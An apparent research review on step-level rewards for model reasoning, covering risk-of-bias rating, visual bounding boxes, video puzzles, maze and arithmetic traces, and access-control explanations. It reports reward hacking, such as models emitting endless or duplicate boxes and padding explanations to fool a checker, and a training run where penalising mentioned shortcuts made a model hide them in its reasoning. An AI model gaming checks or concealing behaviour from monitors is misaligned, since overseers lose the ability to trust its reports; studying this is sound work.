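Adding the step reward to outcome reward improves results by 6.5 points, of which 4.9 come from scoring the answers and 1.6 from scoring the order of the steps. But the step reward alone barely improves on the untrained model. This is surprising because a model that answered the questions correctly would only have to apply a short set of rules to get the rating.

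A program could apply those rules instead. Huang and colleagues tried this with eight existing models and RoB 2, comparing each model's direct ratings with the ratings the rules gave for its answers. Across the five kinds of bias in RoB 2, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 66.6%, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 67.9% to 70.8%. None of the eight did worse overall. Models may therefore not need training to apply rules that are exact. The harder task is reading the trial correctly, which the rules can't check.

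### Following the rules and being right about the trial

A rating can follow correctly from false answers. For the Crohn's disease trial, a model could answer that the paper doesn't report its randomisation method and then give a moderate rating. The rules do lead from that answer to a moderate rating, but the paper does report the method. A program can detect a broken rule from the response alone, but someone has to read the paper to detect a false answer.

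Pronesti and colleagues measure rule-following as coherence, the share of responses in which the model's rating matches the one the path gives for its own answers. Their best model reached 89.5%, compared with 36.2% to 50.7% for three much larger models without this training. They do not report coherence for the model trained with outcome reward, so the contribution of the step reward is unknown. The reward has no separate term for coherence and encourages it only indirectly, by rewarding answers and ratings that match references that agree with each other.

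Their figures don't quite fit together either. By their formula, 75.0% of the best model's responses were both coherent and right. Even if all the incoherent responses were also right, the model's accuracy could be at most 85.5%, but they report 87.9%. The figures may come from different runs.

Huang and colleagues compared models' ratings of 201 trials with published expert ratings and found a large gap between the two kinds of correctness. On bias from randomisation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating followed from its own answers 95.1% of the time but matched the experts' rating only 71.1% of the time. For the older Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 90.9% and 69.2%.

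A model can differ from the experts without being wrong. Another part of the same benchmark tests whether models cite the sentences that experts used as evidence. One item concerns missing data in a trial of treatments for a skin disease, and the only sentence in its answer key is about recruiting 256 patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead cited two sentences about how the researchers analysed the data, one of which mentions filling in missing values. This evidence seems more relevant than the key's, but the benchmark counted the model's correct rating as a blind guess.

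### How often experts agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four people independently applied RoB 2 to 70 trials. Kappa was 0.45 for randomisation, 0.16 for the overall rating and 0.04 for bias due to departures from the assigned treatment. RoB 2 has fixed rules for turning answers into ratings, but these can't ensure agreement when reviewers answer the questions differently.

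Results for the older tool vary more. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, a study of physical therapy trials, reports a kappa between Cochrane and outside reviewers of 0.62 for randomisation and 0.02 overall. The Cochrane reviewers rated 66 trials as high risk, while the outside reviewers rated 31 as high risk. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compares the ratings that different reviews gave to the same trials. The reviews agreed on 90% of ratings for concealing the next assignment from recruiters, 85% for randomisation and 62% for missing data.

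Given these rates, 87.9% accuracy across all kinds of bias seems implausibly high for unfamiliar trials, although physical therapy may be harder to rate than other fields. There may be an overlap in papers, and the model may also have learned the habits of the review teams whose ratings it trained on. Matching those habits would raise its score without making it better at judging trials.

More specific instructions may make the labels more reliable. *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022) studied a review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a first exercise on five trials, the raters' overall agreement (kappa) was −0.15, slightly worse than chance. They then wrote instructions for answering the tool's questions in that particular review. Kappa was 0.11 on the first five trials they rated with the instructions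 and 0.42 on the remaining eleven. Practice probably contributed to the improvement too. The exercise and the writing took about 40 hours for this one review.

### Where else the method could work

A field suits this method if it has a fixed list of questions, a rule that turns the answers into a decision, and records that settle the answers. Risk-of-bias assessment has the questions and the rule, but its records only partly settle the answers. Chess has all three. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a checker for structured reasoning that compares each claim with the rules or with a game engine's output, so it can test both whether a claim is true of the position and whether the conclusion follows.

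Tax calculation and benefits eligibility are good candidates for this approach, at least where the decision depends on amounts, dates and ages in official records. Some medical scores that add up laboratory results are also good candidates. Diagnosis as a whole is less suitable, and Huang and colleagues expect it would need rules that allow for uncertainty. Much of law is a poor fit too, because a statute's test may be exact but still require people to judge whether someone acted reasonably. Even in suitable fields, someone has to keep the rules complete and up to date.

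Tools can also separate facts from judgments. Under the manual for ROBUST-RCT, a newer risk-of-bias tool from Clarity Research (2025), reviewers first establish what happened in a trial, such as whether participants were blinded, and then judge the risk of bias. Training could reward correct answers at the first stage, which reviewers can look up in the paper, and leave the more disputed judgment to people.

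## Images and video: checking visual steps against the scene

A program can compare a location that a model names with one that a person has marked, even though it can't reliably interpret a photograph. In *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, for naming the right regions while it reasoned. On a test of small objects in crowded scenes, it answered far more questions correctly than the same model trained with outcome reward alone. For generated videos, a reward based on written rules also beat a reward from a vision-language model, though by a smaller margin.

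### Comparing two boxes

When the model mentions an object, it writes the coordinates of a rectangle around it, known as a bounding box. The checker compares this with an annotated box by intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}$$

Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels square, but the model's box is 20 pixels too far right. They share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the model's box is also 20 pixels too low, the IoU falls to 0.47.

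Many questions involve several objects, so Wang and colleagues set the box reward to the average of recall and precision. Recall is the average, over the annotated objects, of the best IoU that any of the model's boxes achieves with each object. Precision is the average, over the model's boxes, of the best IoU that each box achieves with any annotated object. If a question concerns a mug and a lamp, and the model draws one box for each with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.6, recall and precision are both 0.7. A third box that touches neither object lowers precision to 0.47 and the box reward to 0.58.

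The model earns another point for a right answer and a third for the correct format. If the format is correct, a right answer with useless boxes earns 2 out of 3 points, the same as a wrong answer with perfect boxes.

### Gains over outcome reward and imitation

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate 35,000 rationales that contain boxes, then used reinforcement learning on 37,000 questions with annotated objects. Their own test, TreeBench, has 405 multiple-choice questions about objects that fill 3% of the image on average. The other two benchmarks also use high-resolution images.

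| Training | TreeBench, right answers | TreeBench, average IoU | V* Bench | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | | 71.2 | 42.3 |
| Imitation | 39.0 | 23.4 | 76.4 | 48.4 |
| Outcome reward, no imitation or boxes | 39.0 | | 86.9 | 46.3 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 38.0 | 27.2 | 87.9 | 51.6 |
| Imitation, then outcome and box reward | 50.4 | 44.0 | 91.1 | 54.9 |

The last two rows differ only in the box reward, which adds 12.4 points on TreeBench, or about 50 questions. The choice of questions can't explain a difference that large, although the study reports no repeated training runs. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, outcome reward scores 3.2 points higher than imitation, and the box reward adds another 3.3. V* Bench is less informative because most of the reinforcement learning questions came from that benchmark's own training set.

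The comparison with imitation is less controlled. Wang and colleagues didn't try further imitation on the 37,000 extra questions, so some of the 11.4-point lead on TreeBench could come from more data. In 4,700 of the imitation examples, they also inserted a random wrong box, followed by the words "Wait, this box seems to be wrong". These examples show the model how to correct itself, but they also train it to write a wrong box first.

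The fully trained model improved on some other visual tests, rising from 66.7 to 75.3 on MMVP, which tests close attention to images. On diagrams and charts it scored about the same as the untrained model. The study gives no outcome-only scores for these tests, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the boxes.

### Earning reward with extra boxes

When Wang and colleagues removed the precision score, the model learned to list boxes endlessly. Its average IoU on TreeBench rose to 78.3, but it never reached an answer and scored zero on all three benchmarks.

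Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* that near-identical boxes can still inflate precision. Suppose the model draws one box for the mug, with an IoU of 0.9, and one for the lamp that misses completely. Recall and precision are both 0.45. If it writes the mug's box five times and the lamp's once, precision rises to 0.75 and the box reward rises from 0.45 to 0.60. Lu and colleagues match each box to at most one object and subtract a penalty for unmatched boxes, so five copies on a single object earn 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. *GazeVLM* (2026) subtracts up to 0.15 when a model's boxes overlap one another.

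Annotations also contain errors. Lu and colleagues get exact coordinates for one set of training documents by recording where LaTeX, a typesetting program, places each piece of text on the page. For questions about documents, however, they rely on existing datasets in which a few of the marked boxes are irrelevant. Their trained model located evidence more precisely, but its answers were about as accurate as those of comparable models.

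### What a correct box leaves unchecked

A correct box shows that the model located the right place, but the model may still misread what is there or answer from general knowledge. In one failure that Wang and colleagues show, the model must say which of ten hand straps on a bus is closest to a girl's head. It draws boxes around straps, counts ten, and picks 6 because that is the option nearest to ten. A box reward would still credit every strap it located correctly.

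They also gave existing models the correct bounding boxes for the objects as text. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 54.1% to 61.0% on TreeBench and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 37.0% to 43.7%, but both still got many questions wrong. The objects clearly matter, since hiding them lowered o3's score from 54.8% to 33.8%, not far above the 28.6% from always choosing option A.

The trained model's gains fit this. It beat the untrained model by 35 points on questions about text in the image and by 24 points on questions about whether one thing is inside or on another. It gained only about two points each on taking another person's viewpoint, putting objects in order and comparing objects.

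Without the recall score, the model reached 45.4% on TreeBench, 7.4 points above outcome reward, although its average IoU was lower (20.6 against 27.2) and it often marked only some of the relevant objects. This complicates the explanation that better boxes produce better answers. A few well-placed boxes may be enough for many questions, or the reward may help by making the model attend to the image more generally.

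Two other methods try to reward what box overlap misses. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) has a vision-language model judge each sentence about the image, including whether a cited box contains what the sentence describes. This covers the reading of the box, but it replaces the checker with a learned grader. *Evidence-RL* (2026) aims at whether the model uses the evidence. It scales the answer reward by a margin $m$, which measures how strongly the evidence region supports the response:

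$$R = R_{\text{answer}}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right) + 0.1\,m$$

A right answer gets a reward of 0.90 if m is 0.2, 0.50 if m is 0 and 0.10 if m is −0.2. This discourages lucky answers, but a poor estimate of m could give a well-reasoned answer little more reward than a wrong one.

### Checking the frames of a video

When a model answers by generating a video, its intermediate steps are visible in the frames. *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 types of puzzle for such models, including mazes, sorting tasks and falling objects. A program creates and solves each puzzle and records the solution. For 100 of the puzzle types, the researchers wrote rules that score the video against the recorded solution, using image-processing software to locate objects by colour and shape, read digits and follow movement.

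In one puzzle, an agent must collect a key and then reach a door without crossing walls. The score is

$$S = \text{path} \times (0.4 + 0.6\,g_{\text{wall}}) \times (0.4 + 0.6\,g_{\text{key}}).$$

The path score averages how close the agent stays to the best route, how much of the route it covers and whether it moves without jumps. $g_{\text{key}}$ is 1 if the agent reaches the key and 0.25 if it doesn't. $g_{\text{wall}}$ starts at 1 and falls by 0.15 for each wall cell the agent enters, down to a minimum of 0.4. If the agent has a path score of 0.9, enters two wall cells and collects the key, the total is 0.74. Missing the key would reduce it to 0.41. The rules are fairly lenient, since even an agent that crosses many walls keeps 64% of its score.

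The scoring for all six puzzles that the study explains in detail checks both the final state and earlier frames. In a puzzle where one ball absorbs others, the final state and the order and manner of absorption count equally. In another, the score is capped at 20% if the ball ends at its target without following its track. Scores for other puzzles may depend mostly on the result, because a single final image is a complete answer for about 70% of the 300 puzzle types.

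The rules produce one score per video, so a false step lowers the reward for the whole response, as in ExecVerify.

### Imitation, a judge's reward and a rule reward

Xu and colleagues started every run from the same five-billion-parameter video model, which had already been trained to imitate solved examples of 250 puzzle types. They then trained separate copies on 50,000 examples from 50 of those types. One copy continued with imitation (second row below). The other two were trained with reinforcement learning instead, one with rewards from the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B and the other with rewards from the rules.

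| Further training | Overall | 50 trained puzzle types | 50 types left out of all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.470 | 0.641 | 0.300 |
| Imitation | 0.503 | 0.679 | 0.328 |
| Vision-language model's reward | 0.508 | 0.671 | 0.345 |
| Rule reward | 0.548 | 0.719 | 0.377 |

The two reinforcement learning runs differ only in the source of the reward, so this is a fair comparison of a program with a learned judge. The researchers tested both models with six ways of generating videos, and the model trained with the rule reward scored higher overall each time, by 0.025 to 0.040. On the left-out puzzles its lead ranged from zero to 0.032, so the evidence for better transfer is weaker than it appears from the table. Training with the rules was also faster, taking 5.1 days on 128 graphics processors, compared with 8.3 days when the judge took up part of their memory.

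The comparison with imitation is less fair. For the table, the reinforcement learning models used a video generation method that adds random noise along the way, while the imitation model used a standard method that doesn't. When all three used the standard method, the model trained with the rule reward scored 0.522, the imitation model 0.503 and the model trained with the judge's reward 0.497. The rule reward's lead over imitation fell from 0.045 to 0.019, though other settings still differed.

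Another problem is that the same kind of rules provided the reward and graded the test, which could favour the rule-trained model, especially on the 50 puzzle types whose exact rules it trained on. For example, the judge-trained model went through a phase of producing grey backgrounds, which lowered its score even though it still moved the objects mostly correctly. Avoiding that error makes a video more faithful but doesn't improve the reasoning. In a separate test, the rules agreed with human votes slightly over 60% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-5.5 and a ceiling of 77%. The study doesn't report human ratings of the three trained models.

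It also doesn't include a run in which the rules inspect only the final frame. The results therefore support using a program instead of a learned judge, but they can't show that checking intermediate frames is better than checking only the outcome.

The results also contain strong evidence for imitation. The first round of imitation raised the same model's score from 0.094 to 0.470 overall, and from 0.122 to 0.300 on the left-out puzzles, much larger gains than any later training produced. The model copied solutions that a program had worked out, as with explanations written from execution traces. A larger model trained only by imitation also improved on seven outside benchmarks, including VideoThinkBench, where its score rose from 25.7 to 52.9. The study reports no outside benchmark results for the reinforcement learning models.

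### Comparing steps with another rationale

Some rewards for visual reasoning compare the model's steps with a reference chain of steps, either alone or together with the image. *H-GRPO* (Peh, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses both. Each step consists of a smaller question, its answer and a box. The method matches these steps to reference steps in whatever order fits best, then averages the question similarity, the answer similarity and the IoU of the boxes. A step whose question and answer score 0.9 and 0.8 still gets 0.6 if its box scores only 0.1, even though only the box score depends on a location in the image. The step scores count only if the final answer is right.

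*Genesis* (2026) compares responses with a reference reasoning chain and does not check bounding boxes. Its training images are edited photographs, and its responses have four parts: an overview of the scene, the key objects, the reasoning and the answer. Qwen3-32B scores whether each step follows from earlier ones, whether the response covers the reference steps, and whether it contradicts itself. According to the study's formula, Qwen3-32B receives the question, the correct answer and the response, but not the image.

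One example asks how many black spots are visible on a football, and the response counts six. A judge without the image can check whether "six" agrees with the reference and the rest of the response, but it can't count the spots. If the reference is wrong and seven spots are visible, a model that correctly counts seven loses credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the reference chains after receiving the answers and instructions to reason towards them. The rationales for medical trials had the same weakness.

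The study compares this reward with an outcome reward on the same data, using a 32-billion-parameter model, and finds gains of zero to 2.24 points across seven benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, the trained model scored 18.6 points above the starting model, but the outcome reward accounted for all but 0.05 points of that gain. Adding imitation before reinforcement learning lowered scores on the benchmarks with the most mathematics. The researchers think copying the reference chains made the model too rigid to find other valid solutions. Rewarding coverage of those chains could have a similar effect.

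## Mazes and reasoning puzzles: whether the written steps produce the answer

Rewarding correct steps can improve a model's answers only if the model uses the steps it writes, which it doesn't always do. Small models that learned to write out a search of the wrong maze before answering solved as many mazes as models that learned to search the right one. On long arithmetic problems, though, models that wrote irrelevant steps did no better than models that wrote none. The content of the steps seems to matter most when the model can't reach the answer without them.

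### Learning to search a maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small language models to find a path between two cells of a 30-by-30 grid. The training examples came from A* ("A star"), a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each one a score:

$$f = g + h$$

Here $g$ is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and $h$ is the number from there to the goal, ignoring walls. At each turn, A* explores the cell with the lowest score and adds its open neighbours to the list. It stops when it reaches the goal.

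Suppose the start is in column 1 of row 0, the goal is in column 3 of row 1, and there is a wall in column 2 of row 0. The record of the search, or trace, begins like this:

```
create 1 0 c0 c3
close  1 0 c0 c3
create 0 0 c1 c4
create 1 1 c1 c2
close  1 1 c1 c2
```

Each line gives a column, a row, $g$ and $h$. "Create" puts a cell on the list, and "close" marks it as explored. The last line closes the cell in column 1 of row 1 because its score of 3 is lower than the 5 of the other cell on the list.

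The models learned by imitation to write a search trace and then a path. A program replayed each trace and rejected it if it entered a wall, jumped between cells that don't touch, or closed a cell that wasn't on the open list. The trace also had to reach the goal and lead to the same path as the answer. The researchers don't list exploring cells in the wrong order as an error, so a valid trace is a legal search but not necessarily the one A* would have made.

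One model, trained on 500,000 mazes with a single route between any two cells, solved 79.9% of new mazes of this kind, and 97.7% of its correct paths followed a valid trace. Another, trained on grids with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2% of new grids of this kind, and nearly one in five of its correct paths followed an invalid trace.

The link between valid traces and correct paths weakened on harder mazes. A model trained on traces of up to 3,500 tokens solved 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 51.8% of those correct paths had a valid trace. But a trace of that length has roughly 850 entries, and one bad entry invalidates it. If errors were independent, a model that got 99.92% of entries right would write a valid trace only about half the time, so many of the invalid traces may be almost entirely correct.

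### Searches of the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each maze and its correct path with the trace of an unrelated maze. The table shows the percentage of new mazes each model solved.

| Training data | Single-route mazes | Caves dug by a random walk | Randomly placed walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-route mazes, paths only | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Single-route mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
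| Single-route mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did at least as well as the others. The researchers conclude that if the aim is performance, requiring traces to be meaningful is unnecessary and possibly misleading. If this were true in general, it would undermine the case for checking steps to improve answers.

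*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) gives two possible explanations for why written steps help. The steps may supply facts and intermediate values that the model needs, or the extra tokens may just give the model more computation before it answers. The maze results fit the second explanation, though the paper presents evidence that content matters more than length. Swapped traces also contain many legal moves between neighbouring cells, so they may have taught the models something about grids in general.

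A further experiment suggests that models do rely on correct traces when they have learned from them. With 50,000 training mazes, swapping a small share of the traces for irrelevant ones lowered accuracy, but swapping more eventually raised it again, to at least the original level. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. However, a few irrelevant traces should have done little harm if the model had been ignoring the content of its traces.

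The largest lead for swapped traces is also hard to interpret because the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on random walls and paths alone. The swapped traces may have helped on those mazes, or they may only have done less harm than the correct ones.

Outcome reward made the traces less reliable on mazes with random walls but not on single-route mazes. On random walls, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On single-route mazes, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and the valid share stayed near 98%. The program that replayed the traces could have supplied a checked step reward, but the study doesn't include such a run. The study shows that imitating true steps isn't always necessary, but it provides little evidence about rewarding them.

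These models had only 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so they had never learned ordinary language. They also handled only a narrow range of problems. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), members of the same group report that a maze model solved only five of 100 grids that contained no maze, and often kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit. But Valmeekam and colleagues found largely similar results when they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so small size and training from scratch can't fully explain them.

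### A different result in arithmetic

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), who include some of the maze researchers, repeated the swap with synthetic school arithmetic problems. Each problem comes with a record of which quantities depend on which, so a program can check whether every step uses the right quantities. In all the arithmetic, each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23.

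In one problem, every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Each manatee in a salt marsh has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), and the number of manatees is three more than that number of ilea, or 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh. The task is to count the organs in the marsh. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which leaves a remainder of 16. Multiplying by the number of manatees gives 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14, the answer.

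The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
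| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Here the swapped traces were slightly worse than no trace. On the longest problems, both models did little better than always answering zero, which would be right about 15% of the time. At 20 operations, correct traces added 65 points of accuracy. This is a counterexample to the idea that any consistent text is enough.

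The difference is probably due to the form of the answer. A path through a maze is a list of moves, so the model can keep working out the route while it writes the path. The arithmetic answer is a single number, so a model without useful steps has to do the whole calculation before writing it.

Scrambling the first tenth of the sentences did not lower accuracy, although none of the resulting traces passed the check. Scrambling 30% of the sentences lowered accuracy by 40 points on problems with 20 operations. The first result is weaker evidence than it seems that the content of the steps doesn't matter, because the first sentence of a trace normally restates a number from the problem, and the scrambled text still contains the names and values. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that we should interpret reasoning tokens as the stored state of a computation, not as English sentences, and scrambled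 text could still store some of that state.

Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes gave the right answer after an invalid trace. Invalid traces preceded 0.5% of its right answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, the program couldn't parse about half of the invalid traces, and most of the rest used a wrong quantity somewhere. In the marsh problem, for example, a model could add the number of manatees instead of the number of glands and still get the right answer, because both are 21. The program compares the quantities in each step but not the operation that combines them, so it can also pass a trace that leads to a wrong answer.

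### Cutting the reasoning short

Nobody can replay most of a language model's reasoning as a program replays a maze search, but researchers can test whether the model needs it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off at different points and made the model answer at once. They define causal importance as

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T),$$

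where $p_k$ is the probability of the model's answer after $k$ of the $T$ reasoning tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 throughout the reasoning, causal importance is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 after that, each cut in the first half contributes 0.53 (using base-2 logarithms) and the average is 0.27. The score also depends on when the jump happens. If it comes after a tenth of the reasoning, the score is only 0.05, even though the early step was just as decisive.

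Sufficiency measures whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers remove any statement of the answer and give the reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Outcome reward lowered causal importance on 19 of the study's 40 puzzle tasks and sufficiency on 17. After training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, where the model's answer was mostly fixed before it began to reason. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its prompt.

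Many of these tasks may not need written reasoning. Yu and colleagues also trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, direct answering worked about as well as reasoning first, with accuracy five points higher on average. On tasks where either measure stayed high, reasoning added 18 points. On hard competition mathematics, outcome reward raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. The complaint against outcome reward is therefore strongest for tasks that the model can learn to do without written reasoning.

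Training the model to imitate a few expert explanations before applying outcome reward greatly improved both measures. The researchers tested this on eight tasks where both had ended near zero, using explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 explanations, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. With the larger sets, accuracy reached roughly 50% to 63%, compared with 30% without any explanations.

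Even without expert explanations, adding either measure to the outcome reward generally raised both measures, but accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome reward alone. On tasks where the model could solve almost nothing beforehand, the extra reward didn't reliably help. The explanations apparently taught the model how to approach the tasks, while the extra reward mostly changed how it used and presented what it could already do.

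Both measures are also open to reward hacking. A model could raise its sufficiency by repeating the question in its reasoning. The researchers tested for this by deleting paraphrases of the question, and sufficiency still improved. A model could also raise causal importance by writing filler before the decisive step, since cutting the reasoning off anywhere in the filler would change the answer.

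### Steps that are true, and steps that matter

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct. One of the study's competition problems asks for the area where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square standing on one corner, with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. After training, the model describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, much of which lies outside the region. It calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 and gets 4.5. A reader could easily recover the answer from this incorrect reasoning, and a program that tested only the equation would accept it.

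A written step can also be true without affecting the answer. In the three-line program that sets x to 3, then 6, then 4, a model might compute the answer, 4, directly and still write that x is 6 after the second line. It would have given the same answer without that step, but a checker would reward the step because it is true.

A true step can also be irrelevant to the question. When Puduppully and colleagues changed a question to ask about a quantity in the middle of a calculation, their model sometimes went on to calculate the later quantities. At 20 operations, the share of right answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates the effect of individual steps in much larger models and finds that only a small subset influence the final answer, though it describes its method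 as approximate.

Other evidence shows that particular steps can matter a great deal. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, use repeated completions to estimate a model's chance of reaching the right answer from each point in its reasoning. The chance often jumps when the model completes a hard step. For instance, 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 looks laborious, but becomes easy with the identity

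$$n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)+1=(n^2+3n+1)^2,$$

which gives 869². Giving a weaker model as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's reasoning also helped it solve problems that had defeated it. That would be hard to explain if only the number of tokens mattered.

But a step may still be needed even if it leaves the chance of success unchanged. As Bachmann and colleagues point out, a model may carry out a long multiplication reliably and still need to write it down. Rewarding only jumps in the chance of success would give such steps no credit.

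An objective that rewards steps for being both true and used needs a checker and a test of whether changing the step changes the answer. A simple version would be

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} c_t\,u_t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if step $t$ passes the check and 0 if it fails, and $u_t$ measures how much the answer depends on it. Multiplying the two matters, because adding them would give credit to true steps that do nothing and to false steps that determine the answer. In the toy program, one could estimate $u_t$ by changing the 6 to a 5, letting the model continue and seeing whether its answer changes from 4 to 3.

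This would be hard to do well. A model that checks its work might correct the 5, which would make the original step look unused, as would having written the value twice. Each test also requires the model to generate more text, and on easy tasks the model might learn from the reward to depend on steps it doesn't need. Grading moves in a game avoids much of this, since every move changes the board.

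None of the step-reward studies above uses such an objective. *StepCodeReasoner* provides some evidence that its model uses the steps, because the model was less accurate when it had to answer without writing out intermediate values. This shows that the steps help as a group, but not which ones matter.

### Pressure on what the model writes

Scoring written reasoning can also change what a model mentions without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.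 In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

Unlike that penalty, a truth check compares a statement with something outside the text, such as a program run, so it penalises false statements without rewarding the model for leaving out true ones. A model might still avoid the check by writing fewer statements that a program can test, unless the task fixes what it has to report, as ExecVerify's questions do. It is unknown whether long training against truth checks would also lead models to omit important parts of their reasoning from the text.

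## Access-control policies: what happens when the checker is imperfect

Rewarding checked steps works only as well as the checker, and few checkers are exact. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why a policy had allowed or blocked a request, using an exact checker in some runs and deliberately flawed ones in others. The exact checker improved the explanations, but checkers that gave full marks for padding made them worse than before training. Several other flaws did little harm.

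### Computing the true reasons

An access-control policy is a list of rules for allowing or blocking requests. In this study the requests come from software agents, and each has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role, the destination and whether the data includes credentials. Each feature has only a few possible values, which makes 124,416 possible requests. A program can decide every request in advance and then work out exactly which features determined each decision.

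Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a set of features sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. They call the set a minimal sufficient reason if dropping any feature would make it insufficient.

Consider a small policy for outgoing email that allows everything except two kinds of message:

- messages that send credentials to an outside address
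- messages from interns with a previous violation

An intern with no previous violation sends credentials to an outside address at night. The policy blocks the message, and the only minimal sufficient reason is that it contains credentials and is going to an outside address. If the intern had a previous violation, the intern's role and record would together be a second minimal sufficient reason.

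The model explains each decision in two to four sentences. A pattern-matching program lists the features that the explanation mentions, $E$, and compares them with the true reasons:

$$P = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \max_{m}\frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $m$ is a minimal sufficient reason, and $U$ contains every feature that appears in at least one such reason. Precision, $P$, falls when the explanation cites irrelevant features. Recall, $R$, is 1 when the explanation covers at least one reason completely. The full reward also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision.

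A simpler checker might ask only whether the cited features suffice. It fixes their values, varies the others and measures how often the decision stays the same. For the intern's email, the two methods give these scores:

| Features cited | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address, credentials | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credentials | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All five | 0.4 | 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
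| Time of day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

Citing everything earns a perfect sufficiency score, because once every feature is fixed, nothing remains that could change the decision.

The trained model exploited this loophole. The sufficiency checker gave full marks to one explanation of a blocked email that cited eight features: the user's role, authentication, permissions and previous violations, the tool, the destination, personal data and credentials. Only three of these determined the decision. Precision was 3/8 = 0.375 and recall was 1, so F1 was 0.75/1.375, or about 0.55.

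Even the exact reward depends only on which features an explanation mentions, not on whether its statements about them are true. An explanation that named the right features but stated the wrong rule could still earn a reward of 1. The prompt also contains the decision, so the model is justifying a known result instead of working one out. The cited reasons are therefore only loosely comparable to steps in a calculation or proof.

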